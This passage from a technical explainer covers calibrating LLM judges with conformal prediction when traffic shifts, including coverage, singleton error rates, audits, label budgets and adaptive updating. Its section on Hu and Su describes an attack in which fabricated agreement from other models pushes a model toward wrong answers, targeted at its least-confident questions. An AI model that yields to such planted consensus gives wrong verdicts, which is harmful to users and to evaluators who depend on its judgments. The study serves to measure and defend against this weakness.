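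The text clusters probably explain why the group methods do worse here. If a cluster is common in the new task but rare in the old one, its share ratio is very large or very uncertain. Group plug-in and CS-WCP then tend to give all its items full sets, including those the judge gets right. When the two tasks have similar cluster shares, the weights change little, and coverage can stay low if the judge makes different mistakes on the new task. A lower α makes the sets larger in every transfer, so it also helps in these cases.

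Shihab and Afrin reply that they picked these values of α after seeing the results, whereas they fixed CS-WCP's settings in advance. A developer without labels from the new task would not know which α to use. The table partly supports this reply, since matching CS-WCP's set size takes an α of 0.075 on the constructed shifts but about 0.02 between tasks. CS-WCP became more conservative on the harder transfers without any change to its settings.

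But this extra caution depends on the group counts, not on how often the judge is wrong. Part of it comes from the smaller counting samples that Shihab and Afrin used between tasks. With thousands of records, CS-WCP would return almost the same sets as WCP with the exact ratios and lose much of its lead over WCP on the constructed shifts.

A developer could also decide in advance to use α = 0.02 whenever traffic might change. On these data, that would have led to 1 failure on the constructed shifts and 31 on the shifts between tasks, but the prediction sets would have been nearly full in both cases.

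### How often the verdicts are right

Coverage counts a full set as a success, although it gives the user no verdict. Users who act only on singletons need to know how often those are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study this use of conformal prediction for two labels. A full set never misses the true label and an empty set always does, so all other misses are wrong singletons:

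error rate of singletons = (share of misses − share of empty sets) / share of singletons

Shihab and Afrin do not report this rate, but it can be estimated from their averages. They give the singleton share for the constructed shifts. Between tasks, it is 2 minus the mean set size if no sets are empty. Ignoring empty sets in both cases gives:

| Method (α = 0.10) | Singletons | Misses | Error rate of singletons |
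|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, constructed shifts | 34.2% | 4.6% | about 13% |
| CS-WCP, constructed shifts | 25.6% | 2.7% | about 11% |
| Plain, between tasks | 39% | 11.8% | about 30% |
| CS-WCP, between tasks | 13% | 3.8% | about 29% |

*Error rates calculated from Shihab and Afrin's averages.*

On the constructed shifts, the mean set sizes and singleton shares imply that plain conformal prediction produces empty sets about 0.3% of the time and CS-WCP almost never does. Counting these empty sets would lower each error rate by less than one percentage point.

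Between tasks, CS-WCP's prediction sets contain the true label 96.2% of the time, but nearly three in ten of its verdicts are wrong. Its 96% coverage therefore does not mean that 96% of its verdicts are correct.

Between tasks, CS-WCP also reduces errors mainly by giving fewer verdicts, and does little to select the more reliable ones. Out of every 1,000 answers, plain conformal prediction gives 390 verdicts, of which 118 are wrong, while CS-WCP gives 130, of which 38 are wrong. The 260 lost verdicts include 80 errors, a rate of 31%, which is almost the same as the 29% among those that remain.

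On the constructed shifts, CS-WCP is better at withholding wrong verdicts. It gives 86 fewer verdicts per 1,000 answers and makes about 19 fewer errors. The withheld verdicts were wrong about 22% of the time, twice as often as the remaining ones.

### How much coverage comes from set size alone

A rule that chooses labels at random, ignoring the answer, has coverage equal to half its mean set size. For example, a rule that gave both labels to 87% of answers and one label chosen by coin flip to the other 13% would have a mean set size of 1.87, the same as CS-WCP's between tasks. Its coverage would be 0.87 + 0.065 = 93.5%. CS-WCP, which uses the judge's scores and the weights, covers only 2.7 points more.

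| Method (α = 0.10) | Coverage | Random rule with same set size | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, constructed shifts | 95.4% | 82.6% | 12.8 points |
| CS-WCP, constructed shifts | 97.3% | 87.2% | 10.1 points |
| Plain, between tasks | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 points |
| CS-WCP, between tasks | 96.2% | 93.5% | 2.7 points |

*The random rule's coverage is half the mean set size. This comparison does not appear in Shihab and Afrin's paper.*

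When one label is much more common, a rule that ignores the answer can do better than the random rule by always choosing that label. In 32 of the 48 summary transfers, 80% of the deployment summaries are incorrect by construction, so always answering "incorrect" would be wrong only 20% of the time. The differences in the table may therefore overstate how much the judges contribute.

### Why the sets are so large

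The sets are large mainly because the judges can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The companion study measures this by how often a judge gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. This figure, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The same eight judges averaged 0.61, even though the prompt included a reference answer.

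A simple model shows what this means for prediction sets. It assumes that half the answers are correct and that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.61 and exactly 90% coverage, only 29% of answers get a verdict, and about a third of those verdicts are wrong. At 96.2% coverage, 12% get a verdict, and 31% of those verdicts are wrong. These figures are close to CS-WCP's results between tasks, even though the model includes no change in traffic. With an AUROC of 0.9 and 90% coverage, 80% of answers would get a verdict, and one in eight of those verdicts would be wrong.

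The verdicts on the constructed shifts are much better than this model predicts for such weak judges. Unequal label shares may explain this. Shihab and Afrin fit the nonconformity score on separate labeled items, 150 for each question-answering transfer. If small models get most answers to a dataset wrong, a fitted score can favor "incorrect" for nearly every answer and usually be right. On a new task with a different share of correct answers, the same score would produce confident mistakes. This would also explain why coverage between tasks was either very high or very low.

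Some of the judges' scores contain no information. In the companion study, Gemma-2 gave no readable number for 20.6% of the answers and Phi-3-mini gave none for 14.1%. Afrin and Shihab recorded a score of 0.5 for those answers. The eight judges' average failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 10.7% when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

Stronger judges should give smaller sets, but neither study measured this. The companion study compares only the accuracy of the judges' stated probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.414 for the eight small judges, 0.299 for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering 0.5. These errors don't translate directly into set sizes, because conformal prediction doesn't need accurate probabilities.

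### Missing comparisons

The most important missing method is GWCP, which Bhattacharyya and Barber designed for this kind of shift. Shihab and Afrin say a full GWCP run is a required experiment. It would show whether the benefits of CS-WCP's intervals outweigh their drawbacks.

The experiments did not test separate thresholds for each group either, although the constructed shifts had enough labels to do so. With a 0.6/0.2/0.2 mix, 150 calibration items give groups of about 90, 30 and 30, and the 50 items in a summary transfer give about 30, 10 and 10. At the 90% level, each group is large enough for a finite threshold.

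The comparison also omits Wang and colleagues' method for unknown groups, Lin and colleagues' prompt-based weights, Wang and Goel's full clipping correction, and RoWCI, the method for judges in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*.

Shihab and Afrin's experiments also have no human ratings and no labels with more than two values. Sheng and colleagues provide some evidence on both. They calibrated three larger judges on news summaries (SummEval) and tested them on dialogue summaries (DialSumm), then did the reverse. Across three judges, four rating criteria and two directions, only one of the 24 cases reached 90% coverage, and average coverage was 59%. Moving the ends of the intervals to permitted ratings raised the average to 73%, with six cases at 90% or more.

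| Judge | Fluency | Consistency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% / 54% | 18% / 67% | 86% / 57% | 85% / 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 47% / 36% | 24% / 50% | 93% / 52% | 82% / 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 47% / 27% | 20% / 38% | 72% / 48% | 87% / 78% |

*Coverage before the adjustment, from Sheng and colleagues. The first figure is for calibration on news and testing on dialogue, the second for the reverse.*

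For consistency ratings, intervals calibrated on news summaries were too narrow for dialogue summaries. With GPT-4o mini, they had a mean width of 0.54 on dialogue summaries and covered 18% of the ratings. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on dialogue summaries instead, the intervals were 1.84 wide and covered 90%. For relevance, news and dialogue summaries need intervals of similar width, and coverage stayed between 78% and 87%. Sheng and colleagues also found that coverage was often higher when the calibration ratings were fairly balanced.

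These losses are much larger than those in the correct/incorrect experiments, although the judges are larger too. One reason is that a set containing both of two possible labels always includes the true one, while a narrow interval on a five-point scale can miss the true score. Between tasks, plain conformal prediction gave about 61% of answers both labels, so its coverage could not have fallen below that level on average.

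Both collections contain summaries, so a developer who grouped traffic by task would probably have put them in the same group. That group would have made up 100% of traffic before and after the change, so neither GWCP nor CS-WCP would have corrected anything.

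## Checking coverage after deployment

Before recalibrating for new group shares, a developer has to notice that the shares have changed. The traffic log is enough to check this. The correction works only if nothing has changed within the groups, and checking that requires new labels.

### An alarm that needs no new labels

The coverage identity turns group counts into an estimate of current coverage. It requires one labeled audit, meaning a random sample of deployment items with known labels that played no part in setting the threshold. The alarm then works as follows:

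1. From the latest audit, record each group's coverage at the current threshold.
2. Every week, count the groups' shares in the traffic log.
3. Multiply each group's share by its recorded coverage and add up the results.
4. Recalibrate if the sum is below a floor chosen in advance, such as 0.88.

Suppose an audit in the running example confirms coverage of 0.96 for short question answering, 0.91 for code and 0.72 for adversarial factuality. The sum starts at 0.902 and falls by 0.024 for every 10% of the traffic that moves from short questions to adversarial ones, so the alarm goes off once about 9% of the traffic has moved.

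A new group has no recorded coverage, so the safe choice is to count its coverage as zero. Under this rule, a new model that writes 5% of the answers lowers the sum from 0.902 to 0.857, which sets off the alarm.

With 300, 100 and 100 audited items in the three groups, the estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points at the old shares and 2.8 points at the new ones, where the 100 adversarial questions get most of the weight. This error depends on the number of audited items, so counting more traffic doesn't reduce it.

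After recalibrating, the developer has to update the recorded coverages, which requires no new labels if the audited items' scores were saved. With a separate threshold for each group, every group's coverage is close to 0.90, so the sum hardly changes and the alarm is mainly useful for detecting new groups.

### Why unlabeled traffic is not enough

The alarm is reliable only if each group's coverage is still what the audit found. If coverage on adversarial questions fell from 0.72 to 0.52 while the shares stayed the same, true coverage would be 0.862, but the sum would still be 0.902. When Sheng and colleagues moved between news and dialogue summaries, average coverage was 59%. The alarm would not have gone off there either if the developer had put all summaries in one group.

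Unlabeled traffic shows some changes within a group, such as longer prompts or lower judge scores. But lower scores could mean that the answers got worse or that the judge did, and you need labels to know which. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for methods that set a separate threshold for each label. Suppose a judge gives low scores to programs that use a new software library. If the programs are wrong, the threshold for the label "correct" can stay where it is. If the programs work, the threshold has to rise. Even an unlimited amount of unlabeled traffic would look the same in both cases, so a method that protects against the second case must return unnecessarily large sets in the first.

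In the extreme case, prediction sets become almost useless. Shihab and Afrin compare two cases, one where every deployment answer is correct and one where every answer is incorrect. Maintaining coverage in both requires each label to appear in at least a share 1 − α of the sets, so the average set size is at least 2(1 − α), or 1.8 at the 90% level. If no sets are empty, at most 20% of answers can get a single label. A rule that ignores the answers does just as well by giving both labels to 80% of them and flipping a coin for the rest.

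Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for a judge's probabilities. If the data fit both a 25% and a 75% chance that an answer is correct, any stated probability is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases.

These results apply when the developer makes no assumptions about how the traffic changes. GWCP and CS-WCP can return smaller sets because they assume that the groups themselves stay the same. Han and colleagues note that such assumptions are consistent with their theorem. A developer who relies on this assumption needs labels from deployment data to test it.

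### A fall in coverage with unchanged shares

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, studied question answering rather than judging. They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Each option's nonconformity score was 1 minus the probability the model gave it. Hu and Su calibrated on the scores from each model answering alone. They then showed each model the same questions again, with a made-up conversation in which other models gave their answers. The other models all agreed on a wrong answer, all agreed on the right one, or disagreed.

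Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when the others agreed on a wrong answer, and rose to about 94% when they disagreed or all gave the right answer. In one run with wrong answers, 19.8% of items lost coverage and 3.2% gained it.

Correcting the group shares would not help because the questions were the same before and after, so every share ratio is 1. Weighted methods therefore return the same sets as unweighted ones, and the alarm described above would stay at 90%. Separate thresholds for the four models didn't solve the problem either. Coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B but was 74% for Mistral-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Qwen2.5-7B.

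Calibrating on items with the misleading conversations restored 90.0% coverage for a predictor that averaged the four models, but its sets grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. This works only if the developer knows in advance what kind of pressure the models will face, and an attacker can change the messages after calibration. A judge that reads other judges' verdicts before giving its own might lose coverage in the same way, but Hu and Su did not test judges.

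### Comparing labels within cells

Shihab and Afrin propose an audit that can detect when something besides the group shares has changed. The developer divides each group into one or more cells before looking at any audit labels, then labels a sample of source items and a sample of deployment items and computes an exact interval for the share of correct answers in each cell of each sample. If a cell's two intervals don't overlap, reweighting the groups cannot fully account for the shift.

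The audit also gives a lower limit on τ + κ, the amount that CS-WCP's theorem subtracts for changes within groups:

τ + κ ≥ ½ × (cell's share of deployment traffic) × (gap between the intervals)

The formula uses a lower confidence limit for the cell's share of deployment traffic. Suppose that limit is 30%, and the interval for the cell's share of correct answers is 0.70 to 0.85 in source traffic and 0.35 to 0.55 in deployment. The gap between the intervals is 0.15, so τ + κ is at least 0.30 × 0.15 / 2 = 0.0225. The formula divides by two because the cell's share of its group may have changed. If the cell is a whole group, this division is unnecessary and the lower bound on τ + κ is 0.045.

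This comparison showed differences in 71 of the 336 transfers between tasks and in none of the constructed shifts. The lower limit was above zero in 16 of the transfers between tasks, and in three after adjusting for multiple tests. The largest value was 0.074.

Finding no difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. The constructed question-answering shifts had only 30 audit labels on each side. If 18 of the 30 labels on one side fall in one cell and half of those are correct, the 95% interval for the proportion correct runs from 26% to 74%.

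The audit compares label averages, so it can miss a drop in coverage. In Hu and Su's experiment, the right answers stayed the same and only the models' scores changed, so the label averages would not have shown the drop. Measuring coverage on the deployment labels would have. With 120 labels, a fall to 75% coverage produces about 30 misses, compared with 12 at the nominal 90%.

### How many labels a direct check needs

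To estimate a coverage of c within 3 points with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

1.96² × c × (1 − c) / 0.03²

labels, which is 384 when coverage is 90%. Within 1 point, it takes almost 3,500.

Sampling by group reduces the number of labels needed. The developer labels more items in groups that are large or whose coverage is far from 0% and 100%, then combines the group results using the deployment shares. The most efficient split makes each group's number of labels proportional to its share times the square root of c(1 − c), where c is the group's coverage. In the running example before the shift, the developer would label 133 short questions, 65 code items and 101 adversarial questions.

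| Case | Random sample | Sampling by group |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, old shares | 377 | 299 |
| Running example, new shares | 667 | 571 |
| 100% coverage for 80% of traffic, 50% for the rest | 384 | 43 |
| Two labels, 30% singletons, a third of them wrong | 384 | 85 |

*Approximate labels needed to estimate coverage within 3 points. The figures assume that the developer knows the shares and has good advance guesses of the group coverages.*

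In the third row, all 43 labels go to the group with 50% coverage, so a developer should add some labels for the other group to check whether its coverage has fallen.

The last row uses the prediction sets as groups. A full set always contains the true label, so the developer needs labels only for singletons and can count the full sets in the log. Any empty sets count as misses. The 85 labels also give the error rate of the verdicts to within about 10 percentage points.

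An overall coverage estimate can hide a failure on a small part of the traffic. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who misled the averaged predictor only on the 10% of questions where it was least confident. Coverage fell from 92.2% to 51.9% on those questions, but only from 90.1% to 86.0% overall. An audit of 384 random questions would include about 38 of those questions, with about 18 misses instead of 3. To identify them, the developer would have to sort the audited questions by how confident the models were when answering alone, because the misleading messages also change the models' confidence.

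Proving that verdicts are reliable takes more labels than estimating coverage. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answered items a developer must label to certify that at most 10% are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the developer needs 179 labels for an 80% chance of success. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 labels per group at that error rate, and 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

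Small changes are also slow to detect. Priye and colleagues changed the labels but not the inputs in a test on sorting user requests by intent. Their monitor detected a change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. At 10% severity, the system could not answer any request with a certificate after it was recalibrated on fresh labels.

### Spending a small label budget

A developer with only a few deployment labels usually gains more by recalibrating with them than by trying to prove that the old calibration has failed. Afrin and Shihab tested a failure certificate that rejects the old calibration if a lower limit on the judge's calibration error exceeds 0.10. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a judge states and how often answers given that probability are correct. In simulations based on real judge records, the certificate detected 2.3% of the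 cases where the old calibration had failed with 512 labels, and 12.8% with 1,024.

In the same study, temperature scaling fitted to 16 deployment labels lowered the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.414 to about 0.243 on average. This method fits a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. It increased the error in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted to source labels.

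These gains in the probabilities don't carry over to prediction sets. For a judge with two labels and the simple score from the four-step recipe, temperature scaling doesn't change the sets if the developer applies it to both calibration and deployment items. It changes the nonconformity scores but keeps their order, so the threshold moves with the scores and the same labels stay below it.

To correct the prediction sets, the developer can use the deployment labels as a new calibration set. With 16 labels, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and expected coverage is 94.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points across calibration sets. With 60 labels, expected coverage is 90.2% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. These figures hold no matter how much deployment traffic differs from source traffic, as long as later traffic resembles the labeled sample. Shihab and Afrin did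 not test this option.

They instead used 60 deployment labels to tune group plug-in for each transfer between tasks. Coverage rose to 98.4%, with measured coverage below 90% in 11 of 336 transfers and a mean set size of 1.92. Without tuning, group plug-in at α = 0.05 has the same mean set size, but measured coverage is below 90% in 27 transfers, so the labels helped enlarge the sets where larger sets were needed. Even so, only about 8% of answers got a verdict, and about one in five of those verdicts was wrong.

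In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) divide the deployment labels into two parts. They use the first part to train a small model that estimates the probability that the original classifier is right. When there are only two possible labels, this estimate replaces the classifier's own probability. For example, if the classifier chooses "correct" and the small model estimates a 60% chance that this is right, "correct" gets a probability of 0.6. They then use the second part to set the threshold in the usual way.

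Unlike temperature scaling, a small model fitted on some of the labels can change the order of the scores, so that the items where a judge tends to fail receive full sets. Coverage reaches the nominal level on average even if the small model is poor. However, splitting 60 labels equally between fitting the model and setting the threshold would leave only 30 for the threshold.

Ensuring coverage for correct and incorrect answers separately takes more labels. By Han and colleagues' formula, a developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage for both needs at least 42 correct and 42 incorrect answers. If only 20% of answers are correct, the developer has to label about 210 answers to find 42 correct ones.

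### Updating the sets as labels arrive

A service that collects labels continuously can adjust its sets after each one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the α used for the next set:

next α = current α + γ × (target α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.10 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the current α by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A covered item raises α by 0.0005.

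The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of items. If the current α drops below 0, every set is full, so there are no misses and α rises. If α goes above 1, every set is empty, so every item is a miss and α falls. Because α can't move far outside this range, its increases after covered items and decreases after misses must roughly balance. Over T labeled items, the miss rate is within 181/T of 10% at this step size. The miss rate can therefore be off by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 items and 1.8 points after 10,000.

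The guarantee does not apply to any particular day. If traffic were steady, full sets for nine weeks and empty sets for the tenth would satisfy it. The method also takes time to respond to a sudden change. Suppose coverage falls to 75% and restoring it requires an α of 0.02. If the miss rate falls linearly with α, it takes about 75 labels to close half the gap and about 245 to close nine-tenths of it.

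Labeling every answer would make the judge unnecessary, so in practice the developer would label a random sample and update using those labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a method that chooses which labels to request.

Labels from people also arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies an update in which each label affects only the item a fixed number of places later. A delay of ten places creates ten separate sequences, each updated with a tenth of the labels, and the limit grows from 181/T to 1,810/T. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) analyzes a single score threshold that moves whenever a label arrives. With scores between 0 and 1 and the same step size, the corresponding limit is about 210/T, so a single threshold is the better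 choice when labels arrive late.

Annotators can also handle only so many items at a time. Wang and Simeone's method picks items for labeling at random and gives more weight to labels that were less likely to arrive. The required capacity of the queue of items waiting for labels grows only with the logarithm of the run's length.

No update rule can correct prediction sets in time if the labels arrive after the traffic has changed again. If labels take two days, Saturday's misses enlarge the sets on Monday, after the weekend traffic has gone. El Halabi and Brandt use the ratio between the label delay and how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when past errors steadily became less informative, but less well when the data switched between distinct states.

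### Refusing to certify

Some recent methods return no guarantee when the data can't support one. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider an operator who wants to answer at least a given share of the traffic automatically and keep the error rate of those answers below a limit. Their procedure searches for a confidence cutoff that meets both requirements in the changed traffic, and refuses if it can't certify one. It refused when they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news (NewsQA).

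The procedure often refuses to certify a cutoff when the weights are estimated. In 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a cutoff in 583 with exact weights but only 8 with estimated ones. All the certified cutoffs met both requirements. The procedure assumes that the labels of given items haven't changed, so it doesn't protect against a change that only labels could reveal.

A calculation can show in advance that a target error rate can't be met. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a system with an overall error rate of μ must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers to keep the error rate of the rest at α. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time must withhold at least 22% of its verdicts to get the error rate of the rest down to 10%, and more if its confidence predicts its mistakes poorly.

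*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests such rules on changed inputs and compares them with answering whenever the conformal prediction set contains a single label. With a 5% error limit, rules certified on the original data let Qwen3-0.6B answer none of the inputs and Qwen3-4B answer 1.4%. When the models answered on every single-label set, Qwen3-0.6B answered 53.6% of the inputs and got 24.5% of those answers wrong, while Qwen3-4B answered 73.8% and got 12.1% wrong.

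### What to do with a full set

A full set leaves the verdict undecided, and Shihab and Afrin advise against forcing one. The developer should send the item to a person or to a stronger check, such as unit tests for code or a more capable judge. The developer should do the same when the set is empty, because an empty set gives no verdict either.

Gupta and Kumar suggest a similar rule for ratings from 1 to 5. They would accept the judge's rating if the set has at most two values and consider human annotation if it has all five. Their fluency sets contained 4.9 values on average, so people would have to rate nearly every summary. To choose the best of several answers, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist. A second statistical test then picks one answer from the shortlist or passes the decision on.

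If the stronger check is another judge, it needs its own calibration set of items that got full sets from the first judge. These items are probably harder than average, so a threshold calibrated on ordinary traffic could be too low for them.

If reviewers see only full sets, their labels can't be used to monitor coverage, because a full set always contains the correct label. Using these labels for adaptive updating would make the sets too small. Each label counts as a covered item and raises α by 0.0005, so 200 of them would move α from 0.10 to 0.20. Reviewers therefore also need to see a random sample of the singletons, and the developer has to weight the labels from full sets and singletons by each type's share of the traffic.
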